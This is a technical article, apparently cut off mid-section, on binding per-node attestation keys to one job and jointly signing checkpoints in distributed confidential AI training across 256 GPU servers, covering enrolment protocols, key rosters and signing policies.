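# Per-node keys and combined signatures in multi-node confidential training

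## Why a distributed confidential training run has many keys

Confidential computing is a family of processor features that prevent a computer's operator from reading or altering what other people run on it. Companies use it to process medical records in rented data centres and to keep proprietary AI models secret from the cloud provider. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software it started, and a customer, auditor or regulator can check that statement later and remotely. This offers a way to prove which program produced an AI model and on which machines.

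The procedure is routine on one machine. But a large model trains on hundreds of machines together, each with its own signing key and its own signed statement, none of which covers the whole model. Someone has to combine these statements. Few people have written about that step, and Atlas, a framework for recording how a model was made, leaves distributed training as future work. Much of the usable material therefore comes from neighbouring fields such as blockchains, where large groups of computers also have to sign one thing together.

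### How one machine gets its key

A virtual machine (VM) is a complete computer in software. A program called the hypervisor runs it on a physical server, and whoever controls the hypervisor can read an ordinary VM's memory. A confidential VM prevents this. On a processor with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP, the hardware encrypts the VM's memory with keys that the hypervisor never gets, and it detects tampering. The property that matters most here is attestation, the hardware's ability to produce signed proof of what it loaded, which *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists alongside secrecy and tamper detection.

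Attestation starts with a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same one. When a confidential VM starts, the hardware hashes the software being loaded, and the result is the VM's measurement. This first hash often covers only the firmware, which then hashes the operating system and programs, but "measurement" here means all of these hashes together. On request, the processor issues an attestation report containing the measurement, some details of the hardware and firmware versions, and a 64-byte field called report data, which software inside the VM can fill with any data. A key rooted in the processor signs the whole report, and a chain of certificates links that key to Intel or AMD.

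Confidential training also relies on digital signatures. A signer has two matching keys, and keeps the private key secret while sharing the public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a short string, called the signature, from a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the message. Nobody can produce a signature that passes this check without the private key.

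A machine that wants to sign things as "the confidential VM running this software" combines the two:

1. The VM boots from a known image, and the hardware measures it.
2. A program in that image draws random numbers inside the VM and computes a key pair from them. The private key sits in encrypted memory.
3. The program hashes the public key together with some context, such as an identifier for the job and a random number that the checker has just chosen, and writes the result into the report data. In symbols, report data = H(public key ‖ context), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to".
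4. The program requests an attestation report. The processor fills in the measurement itself, so the software has no say in that part, and signs.
5. The VM sends out the public key, the context and the report.
6. The checker follows the certificate chain, checks the processor's signature, compares the measurement with the value expected for the published image, recomputes the hash from step 3 and compares it with the report data.

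Step 3 uses a hash because a key, a job identifier and a random number together can easily exceed 64 bytes, while a hash of all three always fits. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a key broker, a service that releases a model's decryption keys only after the receiving environment has passed attestation. Such brokers already commonly use this kind of binding so that they can encrypt the secret to a key that the VM holds.

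If every check passes, the checker knows that software with this measurement, running on a genuine processor, placed this public key in its report. A program that had accepted its key pair over the network from somebody's laptop would get an equally valid report. To conclude that the private key exists only inside the VM, someone has to read the image behind the measurement and confirm that it generates the key itself and cannot export it.

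The private key has to stay inside the confidential environment because a signature doesn't show where it was made. If a copy reaches an ordinary machine, its owner can sign the hash of any file, including a model the training job didn't produce, and the checker will attribute the signature to the measured software. Older signatures also become unreliable, because someone who steals the key can backdate new ones. The only acceptable place for a copy is another machine that has passed the same checks.

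A signing key held in a VM's memory cannot be recovered after the VM is torn down, because teardown destroys the keys that encrypted that memory (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). A machine that restarts therefore needs a new key and a new report.

The processor's report does not cover the graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in training. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU at manufacture so that the GPU can produce its own signed report, and NVIDIA's attestation service checks that report together with the measurements from the CPU. A server with eight GPUs therefore delivers one CPU report and eight GPU reports, but the VM still has only one signing key, which signs all the server's statements about the training run. From here on, "node" means one confidential VM with its GPUs, and "node key" means the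 VM's key pair.

All of this depends on attackers not learning the secrets stored in the chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA's design does not defend against sophisticated physical attacks, and researchers have extracted attestation keys from processors on the market.

### From one node to 256

Memory is the first reason a training run needs more than one VM, and therefore more than one key. A common training recipe stores about 16 bytes per parameter: the parameter itself in 16-bit form, its gradient (the correction computed at each step), a more precise 32-bit copy, and the optimizer's two running averages. Asad and Grunseid give 183 GB of usable memory for an NVIDIA B200 GPU, so eight of them have 1,464 GB, enough for about 91 billion parameters with no space left for intermediate results. Many current models are several times larger.

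Time is the other limit, even when the model fits on one server. In the same benchmark, a 41-billion-parameter model trained on eight B200s at 550 teraflops, a figure that Megatron, the training software, normally reports per GPU. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. At that rate per GPU, training on a trillion tokens would take one such server about 21 months, and 256 of them two and a half days if they lost no time to coordination.

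A distributed training job divides its work among numbered processes called ranks. There is usually one rank per GPU, so a node with eight GPUs usually holds eight ranks. The ranks divide the model's parameters and optimizer data among themselves in parts called shards. They also commonly keep several complete copies of the model, each of which trains on different data. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest case, where each GPU has a full copy. At every step the GPUs average their gradients, so all copies make the same update and remain equal.

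The example throughout is an invented run with 256 nodes of 8 GPUs each, which makes 2,048 GPUs, 2,048 ranks and 256 node keys. The model state is split into 64 shards and each node holds one, so 64 nodes hold a complete copy and the run keeps four copies. For a model with a trillion parameters, the state would take up 16 TB of memory, or 250 GB per shard, which leaves each node ample space for computation.

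### What the hardware allows at the end of 2026

The number of keys depends on how much hardware fits inside one attested boundary. NVIDIA, whose GPUs dominate this kind of training, offers boundaries of several sizes. The last column below gives the number of keys for the example's 2,048 GPUs, assuming one key per running copy of the operating system.

| Hardware and mode | Attested unit | GPUs in the unit | Node keys |
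|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | VM | 1 | 2,048 |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | VM | 8 | 256 |
| Blackwell HGX B200 or B300 | VM | up to 8 | 256 with full VMs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | rack | 72 | 512 (29 if a rack shares one key) |
| Confidential Bare Metal, eight-GPU server | server | 8 | 256 |

Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, was NVIDIA's first with confidential computing. Its original mode gives each VM a single GPU. NVIDIA later added support for several such VMs on one server, according to the August release notes for its confidential-computing software (NVIDIA, 2025), but operations that involve more than one GPU do not work in this mode, so it is poorly suited to large training jobs. The alternative is Protected PCIe, which gives one VM all eight GPUs of a server and the four switches between them. NVIDIA has extended attestation in that mode to the switches. However,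 Nertney and Mandakolathur note that traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, is unencrypted, so anyone able to tap those links inside the server could read it.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink as well. Nertney and Mandakolathur described VMs with up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but that month's release notes still allowed only one GPU per VM. Support for larger VMs came later. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user confirms that eight-GPU B200 systems work with the 590 series driver, and NVIDIA's 2026 material lists both the B200 and the B300 with up to eight GPUs per VM. An operator could in principle split a server into smaller VMs and end up with more keys. This isn't possible under Kubernetes, the usual software for managing clusters, because NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* page for confidential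 containers requires every GPU on a host to go to the same VM, so each server has one key.

On both generations, the boundary ends at the edge of the server. Clusters normally connect their servers with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential mode disables it because the network card is outside the protected area, and the August 2025 release notes list the feature as incompatible. Data bound for another server must first pass through the VM, where software has to encrypt it. Each server remains a separate confidential VM with its own key. A newer standard for attaching devices to confidential VMs, TDISP, could bring the network card inside the boundary, which would speed up the traffic but keep the VMs separate. Asad and Grunseid found that the necessary hardware and driver support had not yet shipped for their system in June 2026.

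Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the security boundary to the whole rack. NVIDIA describes the rack on its product page as one security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them, and calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment (the general term for hardware-protected areas of this kind) in the post that introduced the platform. The example's 2,048 GPUs would fill 28 racks and part of a 29th. The run could need more than 29 keys, however, because a signing key belongs to running software, and each rack has 18 trays that would ordinarily boot their own operating systems. Each tray holds two CPUs and four GPUs, so one key per tray makes 512 keys, twice as many as with eight-GPU servers. NVIDIA's product page does not specify whether there is one key per rack or one per tray. In the abstract of a conference talk on NVIDIA's attestation, Nertney and Gilson (2026) describe attesting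 dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system as a challenge. One difficulty they list is binding the separate components so that nobody can substitute one for another or relay a genuine component's evidence from elsewhere.

The newest option, Confidential Bare Metal, runs without a VM. Jiemian News (2026), in *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, reported that NVIDIA launched it on 21 October 2026. It lets AI developers run on dedicated servers at a cloud provider and manage the software stack themselves. The launch also extended confidential computing to the Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack and to eight-GPU Rubin servers. ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* lists Google Cloud among the first providers to offer the rack-scale version on bare metal. Without a hypervisor, attestation describes the server and everything it booted. The number of keys stays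 at 256 for eight-GPU servers, but the method of binding them may be harder to apply. It needs a field in the signed evidence that the software can fill, and NVIDIA's product page does not specify what the evidence for a bare-metal server contains. The example run therefore stays with eight-GPU Blackwell servers and confidential VMs, for which every step of the binding exists today.

### What confidential training costs

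Until recently, confidential training was too slow to justify a run with 256 keys. In January 2025 Lee and colleagues measured training on four H100 GPUs, each a separate protected enclave, and found that an iteration took on average eight times as long as without protection. The worst case, a large GPT-style model, took 41.6 times as long. The GPUs averaged their gradients by passing pieces around a ring, which takes six rounds with four GPUs. In every round, the sender had to encrypt its piece and compute an authentication tag, and the receiver had to decrypt the piece and check the tag. Computing the tag is largely sequential, so GPUs do it slowly. Larger models also trigger more of these exchanges in each iteration.

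Blackwell does the encryption in the NVLink hardware, which has changed the overhead. Asad and Grunseid ran each job with confidential mode on and off, changing nothing else, on one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s. With confidential mode on, a dense 41-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision was 13% slower, going from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds per step. A mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters, which uses only part of the network for each token, was 11% slower. The dense model in 8-bit precision (FP8) was 24% slower, going from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds per step.

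They attribute the whole loss to encrypted traffic between GPUs and found the arithmetic itself unaffected. Their bandwidth tests on four of the GPUs are consistent with this. The operation that sums data across GPUs dropped from 185 to 156 GB/s, a fall of 16%, although their table lists it as 10%. Their explanation of the FP8 result is less convincing. They argue that FP8 shortens the computation, so communication takes up a larger share of each step, but their FP8 step was already slightly longer than the 16-bit one with encryption off. Their advice to stay with 16-bit on this setup holds even if that explanation is wrong.

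The two studies used different hardware and split the model differently, so the drop from eightfold to 13% doesn't cleanly measure progress. More importantly for a run of 256 nodes, neither study measured training across servers. Without GPUDirect RDMA, gradients have to leave each GPU through the encrypted link to its CPU, which Asad and Grunseid measured at about 10 GB/s for large transfers and only 3.5 GB/s in a different test. In the trillion-parameter version of the example, each GPU is responsible for about 4 GB of gradients, and averaging them over four copies of the model means sending about 6 GB per step. That would take about 0.6 seconds at the higher rate and 1.7 at the lower, compared with 0.12 seconds over the 400-gigabit network card that each GPU in a large cluster typically has. Traffic among the 64 nodes of a single copy would add to this. By this rough estimate, the delay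 looks bearable for steps that last ten seconds or more.

### The claim to be verified

A training run periodically saves its state to storage as a checkpoint, and the last checkpoint contains the finished model. In the example, a checkpoint consists of 64 shard files. Each file is hashed, and a short document called the checkpoint manifest lists all 64 hashes along with the job identifier, the training step number and the current epoch. (Here an epoch is a stretch of the run during which the set of nodes does not change, not a pass over the training data.) With 32-byte hashes, the list takes up 2 KB, while the shard files total more than 10 TB for a model with a trillion parameters. Changing a single weight changes the hash of its shard and therefore the hash of the manifest, so the manifest's hash can represent the entire checkpoint.

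A verifier wants to establish that this checkpoint came from this job, run by these machines with this code. Each part of that claim needs its own evidence. For the checkpoint, the verifier hashes the files and compares the results with the manifest. For the code, the measurements in every node's report must match the published training image. The key roster identifies the machines by listing the node keys and attestation reports that belong to the job during the epoch in question. The job itself appears only as an identifier, which every piece of evidence must carry.

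No single node's signature can cover both the whole checkpoint and how it was trained. Node 17, for example, stores one of 64 shards and can sign a hash of it, but it cannot access the other 63 or check how other nodes computed the gradients they sent. Sixty-four signatures, one per shard, would cover every byte of the checkpoint but leave out 192 of the 256 nodes. If just one of those nodes ran altered code, its gradients entered the averages at every step and affected the entire model. The evidence therefore has to cover all 256 nodes, even though four nodes hold each shard.

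Collecting 256 valid reports also doesn't prove that the nodes belong to the same job. A developer may run the same image for many jobs at once, for different customers or with different data, and the nodes in all those jobs have the same measurement and genuine hardware. An operator could fill the roster with nodes from several jobs, and every report would still pass.

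## Tying every node's key to the same job

Suppose a company promises a hospital that it will train a diagnostic model on 256 attested nodes, but uses only 200, along with 56 ordinary servers running altered code. To hide the substitution, it adds 56 attestation reports from another job that runs the same image. The hospital's auditor checks all 256 reports and finds nothing wrong with any of them.

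A similar mix-up can happen by accident. A launch script that retries a job after a timeout may leave nodes from the first attempt running, and both attempts have the same name, image and settings. To rule out both cases, each node's evidence has to show which run the node belonged to and which other nodes it worked with.

### The enrolment procedure

There seems to be no published protocol for tying the keys of all the nodes in a training run to the same job, but the parts exist elsewhere. The closest design is *SRAS* (Tian, Shen and Li, 2024), which Intel engineers built for companies that want to compute together without trusting each other. It uses SGX, Intel's older technology, which protects a single program (called an enclave) instead of a whole VM.

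The procedure starts with a job identifier, before any node boots. A good one is a hash:

job identifier = H(job description ‖ random number)

The description lists the measurement of the training image, the hashes of the settings and of the dataset's file list, and the number of nodes, so a run on different data has a different identifier even if someone gives it the same name. The random number distinguishes two runs with the same description, as long as someone generates a new one for every launch. SRAS uses a similar value, a random session ID in a policy file that all participants agree on. The participants replace this ID whenever the collaboration changes.

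The other component is an enrolment service, which checks the nodes' reports and admits their keys to the key roster. For the example run, enrolment could work like this:

1. The service sends the node a challenge, which is a random number that it has just drawn.
2. The node has generated its key pair at boot. It collects the reports of its eight GPUs and asks the processor for an attestation report with report data = H(public key ‖ job identifier ‖ challenge ‖ hash of the GPU reports).
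3. The service checks the report as it would for a single machine, measurement included, and recomputes the hash from its own copies of the job identifier and challenge. It also checks the firmware version and the GPU reports.
4. The service adds the node's key and evidence to the roster. Once there are 256 entries, it closes the list and computes its hash.
5. The service sends the roster to all nodes. Each node checks that its own key is on the list, that the job identifier is the one it started with and that there are 256 entries. It then signs the roster's hash with its node key, or requests a second attestation report that carries the hash in its report data.

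The GPU part follows a system described in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026). In that system, each machine nests its GPU report and some details about itself in the user-data field of its TDX report, and repeats the attestation about every 72 minutes. The example instead puts only a hash of the GPU reports in that field and includes the reports themselves in the roster.

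The second report in the last step needs no special hardware support. On AMD processors, a program inside the VM can request reports through a call described in the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*.

### What goes wrong without each step

If the hash leaves out the public key, anyone who copies a genuine report from the network can present it alongside their own key.

The challenge keeps old reports out. Without it, an operator could fill empty places in the roster with nodes it had already shut down. The last step would expose those nodes because they can no longer sign the roster, unless somebody had extracted their private keys while they were running.

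Without the job identifier, the service can enroll a node from another run if the operator forwards the challenge to it. That node answers correctly because it cannot distinguish one run's challenge from another's. When the identifier is used, the node hashes its own run's identifier into the report data, which then doesn't match the value the service expects. This works only if the image accepts one job identifier at startup and refuses any other until the node reboots.

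If measurements aren't compared, any genuine confidential VM can join, including one whose software signs whatever it receives. If nobody closes the list, there are only individual admissions, and an operator can later pick any 256 that look good.

The last step matters most, because every earlier one concerns a single node. Suppose the operator launches the image twice with the same job identifier, creating runs A and B with 256 nodes each. All 512 nodes can produce reports with the right measurement and identifier. If the enrolment service is faulty or dishonest, it can admit nodes from both runs and compile a roster with 128 from each. Every entry passes every check even though the listed nodes never all worked together, so the roster alone doesn't prove that its nodes belonged to the same run.

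If the nodes must sign, those in run A sign the hash of A's roster and those in run B sign the hash of B's. The mixed roster has a third hash, which no node has signed. The operator can't collect the missing signatures afterwards, as long as the image signs only one roster per epoch.

The image also has to enforce a second rule, that it may exchange training data only with nodes whose keys are on the roster it signed. Otherwise the signature only acknowledges the roster, and the company in the opening example could still connect its 56 ordinary servers. A verifier can confirm that the image enforces both rules by reading its source code. If it does, 256 signatures on one hash mean that these nodes could train only with each other.

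A signature adds almost no overhead. The second report takes one more call to the hardware, but it also protects against a stolen node key, since a thief could sign the roster's hash but could not make the processor put that hash in a report. The report has to be stored next to the roster, because adding it to the roster would change the hash.

SRAS comes close to this last step. Each participant's program puts a hash of its public key and the common policy into its report. It checks that the other reports carry the same policy hash and come from hardware that the policy permits, then broadcasts a signed "yes". The work begins once every participant has sent one. As Tian and colleagues define it, the "yes" accepts the other parties' policy but does not cover a list of keys. Their prototype distributes the evidence over a blockchain, which gives all participants a common record. A training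 cluster normally has no such record, so the nodes have to sign the list of keys.

### A value fixed at launch

The procedure relies on software in the node to fill in the report data correctly. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily this can fail in SCONE, a framework for running ordinary programs in SGX enclaves. For Python programs, SCONE's measurement covered the interpreter but not the script, so an attacker could start the victim's interpreter with a different script. The paper's attack script, 33 lines of Python and 76 of C, produced reports with any report data the attacker chose. A second program, running outside any enclave, put its own key into such a report and posed as the victim's application. SCONE's verification service accepted the report because it was valid and had the expected measurement, then sent the application's secrets to that program.

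Most training code is written in Python. If an image loads its training script or libraries from an unmeasured disk after boot, an operator can change them to make the node produce attestation reports that confirm any job identifier. The measurement must therefore cover the scripts and libraries, or the measured part of the image must check them against fixed hashes before loading them.

The job identifier can instead go in a field that software inside the VM cannot change. SEV-SNP has one called host data. It holds 32 bytes, the size of a common hash, according to a draft standard, IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024). The hypervisor supplies the value when it finishes launching the VM, and the processor copies it into attestation reports without interpreting it, according to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*. Kata, which runs containers inside VMs, binds a policy to the VM by putting the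 policy's hash in this field. TDX has comparable configuration fields that the host also sets at launch.

Matching host data shows only that the nodes had the same configuration, not that they belonged to the same run. The operator controls the hypervisor and can launch two VMs, or two clusters of 256, with the same host data. Gregor and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacker can start and configure the victim's enclave any number of times.

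The remedy is to give every instance its own measurement. Before a launch, the verifier generates a one-time token. The host adds the token and the verifier's identity to the enclave on an extra page of memory, which the processor measures with everything else. The verifier can predict the resulting measurement because it knows the state of the hash calculation just before the extra page and can continue from there. The verifier accepts each token only once. Fetching the page added about 26 milliseconds to each start, and a PyTorch training benchmark ran 13.2% slower overall.

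Host data could serve the same purpose in a training cluster. The enrolment service would generate 256 tokens for the job, and the hypervisor would put a different one in each VM's host data. The host could still launch two VMs with the same token, but only the first to enrol would join the roster. No published system appears to use host data in exactly this way.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), a system for confidential VMs with GPUs, does something similar with VM identifiers. Every new VM gets its own entry in a policy held by an attested service. The service checks the reports of the VM and its GPUs and marks them as attested, which ensures that only one instance of that VM exists. It also issues the VM a signing key, but this is less secure than a node key because its secrecy depends on the service.

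Both kinds of token require someone to track which ones have been used. A launch value alone therefore cannot tie nodes to one run, but it is a useful addition to a service that can.

### An attested service that issues certificates

Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) describe such a service for Kubernetes clusters in *C8s*. By default, each pod (a group of containers that run together) gets its own confidential VM. The design also allows one confidential VM per server, which they consider attractive for training by a single customer. This one-per-server layout matches the nodes of the example run.

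The Certificate Distribution Service (CDS) runs in confidential VMs. It sends each joining node a random number and makes five checks on the report it gets back. The key that signed the report must chain to the hardware manufacturer, and the signature must be valid. The measurement must be on a list of permitted ones, the firmware must meet a minimum version, and the random number must match. The CDS also checks that a hash of the node's public key matches the one in the report, and then issues a certificate for that key.

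Certificates expire within hours, and each renewal repeats all the checks. A machine whose firmware has fallen below the minimum, or whose image is no longer permitted, drops out when its certificate expires. Asad and colleagues rely on expiry instead of a separate list of revoked certificates.

The CDS also signs a list that clients download so they don't have to check every machine themselves. The description of this list is inconsistent. In two places it is described as containing the public keys of the attested machines, which would make it almost a key roster. Elsewhere it is described as containing only the service's own key and the permitted measurements, which wouldn't show which machines are present.

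None of the checks involves a job identifier. If a cluster runs two jobs from the same image, the nodes of both get equally valid certificates. When there is one VM per server, the evidence does include each pod's namespace (a Kubernetes label for grouping resources) and ID. But the Kubernetes control plane assigns both, and C8s treats the control plane as untrusted.

The design would need two additions to work for a training run. First, either the job identifier must go into both the report data and the certificate, or each job must have its own instance of the service with its own signing key. Second, the nodes must sign the finished list, which C8s does not require.

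Someone also has to check the service. In C8s, the operator does this by hand when installing it, and clients repeat the check when they first connect. A hospital that doesn't trust the operator can rely only on its own check. It should also check who controls the list of permitted measurements. In C8s, the operator signs that list, so the hospital has to compare the list with the measurement of the training image it has reviewed.

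#### If someone compromises the service

An attacker who obtains the CDS's signing key can issue certificates to machines that never passed attestation, letting them impersonate genuine ones. Asad and colleagues point out that the attacker still cannot decrypt recorded traffic or read the memory of other VMs, because the CDS never has the keys for either. But in a training run, a single false certificate is enough to do harm, because one altered node affects the whole model.

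If the operator kept only the certificates, theft of the key that signs them casts doubt on the entire roster, because the thief can backdate new ones. If the roster also contains every node's full attestation report, a later verifier can repeat all 256 checks, and a false entry will lack a genuine report. The service is then mostly a convenience, but the verifier still cannot repeat the freshness test, because only the service could confirm that a challenge was new when it was sent.

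An outage does less damage because existing certificates remain valid until they expire, although no new machine can join in the meantime. The CDS runs as two replicas to make an outage unlikely. A long one could still stop a training run that lasts weeks if its certificates last only hours. Constellation, another confidential version of Kubernetes, has a join service with a comparable role for nodes that arrive later.

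### Nodes that attest each other

The nodes can also do without a service if each checks the reports of all the others. Each node then has to know which measurements to accept. Writing these into the nodes' programs creates a circular dependency when the programs differ. Suppose programs 1 and 2 must each contain the other's measurement. Inserting program 1's measurement into program 2 changes program 2's measurement. The developer then has to update program 1, which changes its measurement too, and so on without end.

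Chen and Zhang (2020), in *MAGE*, found a way out that uses how hash functions work. A function such as SHA-256 reads its input block by block and keeps a short internal state. Anyone who knows the state after the first part of a file can finish the calculation with only the second part. Let Cᵢ be program i without any information about the others, and s(Cᵢ) the state after hashing it. The developers collect these states in a list:

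L = s(C₁) ‖ s(C₂) ‖ … ‖ s(Cₙ)

Every program ends with the same appended list, L, so the measurement of program i is H(Cᵢ ‖ L). Program 1 can calculate the measurement of program 2 by taking s(C₂) from its own copy of L and continuing the hash from there, with L as the remaining input. There is no circular dependency because L depends only on the unfinished programs.

Chen and Zhang's method adds little overhead. In their SGX prototype, a single 4 KB page of memory holds the entries for 85 programs. That page and the necessary code together add 62 KB, and deriving one measurement takes 21.7 microseconds. Chen and Zhang expect the method to work for AMD's confidential VMs too, since the measurement of those VMs is also a hash of memory contents.

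The main drawback is that a change to any program changes L, so the developers have to rebuild all the programs. Chen and Zhang defend this by arguing that a new version needs a new inspection anyway. Tian and colleagues object that companies would have to develop and release their programs centrally, which brings back the central party that MAGE was meant to remove. Their objection is strong for independent companies but weak for a training cluster, where a single team usually builds all the software.

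Most training runs don't need MAGE, because every node boots the same image. A node can read its own measurement from its report and require the same value from every other node. SRAS works this way, and so did an earlier protocol for copying systems between machines with security chips, which Chen and Zhang cite. This comparison shows only that the nodes are alike. If all 256 run the same altered image, they will accept each other, so an outside verifier still has to compare their shared measurement with the published one.

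A job that uses separate programs for training, data loading and coordination can keep this advantage by packing them into one image and choosing each node's role at startup. Each node's roster entry should then include its role, because the measurement no longer shows it.

#### Reports that list their neighbours

A node can know what the other nodes run without knowing which nodes they are. *Composite Enclaves* (Schneider, Dhar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem within a single computer, where an application may consist of several protected parts on the processor and on attached devices. When a verifier requests a report from one part, it also receives a list of identifiers for the parts connected to that one. The verifier then attests those parts too and checks that the lists match. The paper warns that an attacker could change the connections after one attestation and before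 the next, and it adds a mechanism to guard against this.

The identifiers do not extend to a cluster. A small program on each machine assigns them, and it may reuse an identifier after a part has shut down. Node keys are a good replacement, since every node generates a new one at boot. The nodes could first exchange their public keys and then each request a single report with

report data = H(own public key ‖ job identifier ‖ hash of all 256 public keys).

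Every report then covers the whole group, so no second report is necessary. The nodes don't need a separate challenge either, because each finds its own new key in the list and so knows that the other reports were made after it generated that key. The drawback is that if one node fails the checks, the list changes and all the others have to request new reports.

#### A deployed example

NVFlare, NVIDIA's software for federated learning, already has participants check each other, using a procedure described in its *Confidential Computing* documentation. Federated learning lets several organisations train a model together while each keeps its data on its own machines, so no participant has much reason to trust a server run by another.

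Every participant generates a token with its attestation evidence when it starts, and clients send theirs to the server when they register. When someone submits a job, the server checks the tokens of all clients selected for it. If they pass, the server sends the tokens to these clients, and each one checks the server and all the other clients against its own security policy. A client whose policy isn't met can decline, and the server then leaves it out of the job. The software supports SEV-SNP, TDX and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

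Each client applies its own policy, so a server that is too lenient cannot force an unsuitable partner on anyone. But the tokens are created before the job, so they cannot contain its identifier. The server's list determines which clients belong to a job, and the documented procedure has no step in which the clients sign that list. This may be enough for NVFlare's purpose, since each organisation wants to know whether it can safely take part now, but an auditor a year later would need a signed list.

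### The number of checks

With a service, the example run needs 256 checks, or 512 if every node also checks the service. If every node checks every other, it needs 256 × 255 = 65,280 checks.

The nodes split the larger number of checks and work in parallel, so each makes only 255. If a check takes 10 milliseconds, a node finishes in under three seconds. Producing the reports could take longer. If every node sent its own challenge to every other, each processor would have to sign 255 reports, and Asad and colleagues note that attestation hardware has limited throughput. With one hash of all the keys, as in the formula above, each processor signs only one report.

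Mutual checking scales badly. Doubling the nodes to 512, the number of keys in the rack-scale version of the example, quadruples the checks to 261,632. It also adds ways to fail, since a temporary network fault between any two nodes can keep the job from starting.

A compromise is to let one node act as the enrolment service. It runs the same measured image as the rest, so the others can check it by comparing its measurement with their own. This requires no separate software and takes 510 checks, since the node checks the other 255 and each of them checks it.

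### A roster entry

Whichever method the operator chooses, the result is a roster with one entry per node. The example entry below is for node 17, which uses AMD processors. Its values are invented, and all numbering starts at zero.

| Field | Node 17 |
|---|---|
| Job identifier | 7c1e…40a9 |
| Epoch | 1 |
| Role and ranks | trainer, ranks 136 to 143 |
| Shard | 17 (also on nodes 81, 145 and 209) |
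| Public key | 9b04…e17c |
| Challenge | 2f68…b3d5 |
| Measurement | e5d2…0f91 |
| Host data | 51ca…7e06, the node's one-time token |
| GPU evidence | c830…16fb, the hash of eight GPU reports |
| Report data | a47d…925e, the hash of public key, job identifier, challenge and GPU evidence |
| Attached files | CPU report, eight GPU reports, certificates |

The measurement, host data and report data also appear in the CPU report, which the processor signs, so altering them in the entry would create a mismatch. The job identifier, public key, challenge and GPU evidence are protected indirectly, because changing any of them changes the report data. Only the epoch, role, ranks and shard have no hardware evidence behind them. They depend on the signatures over the roster's hash, so each node should check its own values before it signs. Listing the chip's identifier as well would help a verifier recognise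 two nodes on the same processor.

For a run like the example, with one owner and an outside verifier, an attested service with one-time tokens fits best. It needs few checks, and if the roster includes the full reports and every node signs it, a compromise of the service is much easier to detect. Mutual attestation suits a few organisations that cannot agree on whose service to trust. If their programs differ and rarely change, MAGE can supply the measurements. Otherwise, an agreed SRAS-style list is easier to maintain. A launch value alone is enough only when everyone trusts the operator and the concern is a node that starts with the wrong settings. Even then, it will not catch a script that retries a job and reuses the old value.

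## Who should sign a checkpoint

Training can start once all 256 nodes have signed the roster. The run then saves checkpoints regularly, and each must be signed separately because the roster shows which nodes took part but not what they produced. The operator could let one coordinator sign, require all 256 nodes to sign, or accept signatures from a subset.

No published system appears to have many attested nodes jointly sign a training checkpoint. Existing tools sign from a single place. The counting rules in this section come from other distributed systems or follow from the example's layout, and the failure figures are calculations for that layout.

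### What a node can vouch for

Node 17 can sign the hash of its shard together with the job identifier, epoch and step. The signature is a claim that the measured software on node 17 held this exact version of the shard at that step.

A node can also sign the hash of the whole manifest, although it cannot verify the other 63 entries. This signature is useful only if the image prevents the node from signing unless the job identifier, epoch and step match its own and the entry for its shard equals the hash it computed. A signature from node 17 then confirms one entry, and signatures from 64 nodes with different shards confirm all of them.

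Collecting 64 signed shard hashes without a signed manifest would let someone assemble a checkpoint that never existed. Suppose the training program crashes at step 5,200 and resumes on the same VMs from the checkpoint at step 4,000. The keys, roster and epoch stay the same, and the run passes step 5,000 a second time. GPU arithmetic doesn't always repeat to the last bit, so the second result may differ from the first. Every shard would then have two validly signed versions for step 5,000, and someone could mix them. When nodes sign the manifest, each one compares it with the shard version it currently holds, so it rejects a mixture that contains its other version.

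A save could then work like this:

1. Each node hashes its shard in its own protected memory and only then writes it to storage.
2. It signs the hash and sends it to the coordinator, which can be one of the 256 nodes.
3. The coordinator compares the hashes from the four holders of each shard and writes the manifest.
4. Each node checks the manifest by the rule above and signs its hash.
5. The coordinator stores the manifest with the signatures once they satisfy the signing policy.

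Training can continue during the last four steps.

The Megatron training software already does part of this. NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.validation* documents a check by rank 0 that the shards cover every tensor without overlapping, and a function that lists the SHA-256 hash of every file in the checkpoint's directory. The documented list has no signature, so anyone who can write to the directory can change a file and update the list to match. The function also reads the files only after they reach storage, which the operator controls in a confidential run. The operator could change a file before the function hashes it, which is why the first step above hashes the shard in memory.

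### One signature from the coordinator

Under the simplest policy, the verifier checks one signature against one key. The signature is a claim that the coordinator's software built this manifest from the hashes it received. To know whether those hashes came from the right nodes, the verifier has to confirm in the source code that the coordinator accepts only signed hashes from nodes on the roster and compares the hashes from the four holders of each shard.

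Anyone who controls the coordinator, or has copied its key, can sign a manifest for any files, including a model from a different run, and the other 255 nodes cannot prevent it. An attacker who controls an ordinary node can do much less, because the node's false hash will differ from those of the other three holders.

If node 17 fails, the coordinator still receives the hash of shard 17 from three other nodes. If the coordinator is slow, the signature arrives late but training continues. If the coordinator fails, no node can sign the checkpoint. Its key is lost with the VM, so a replacement needs its own key on the roster.

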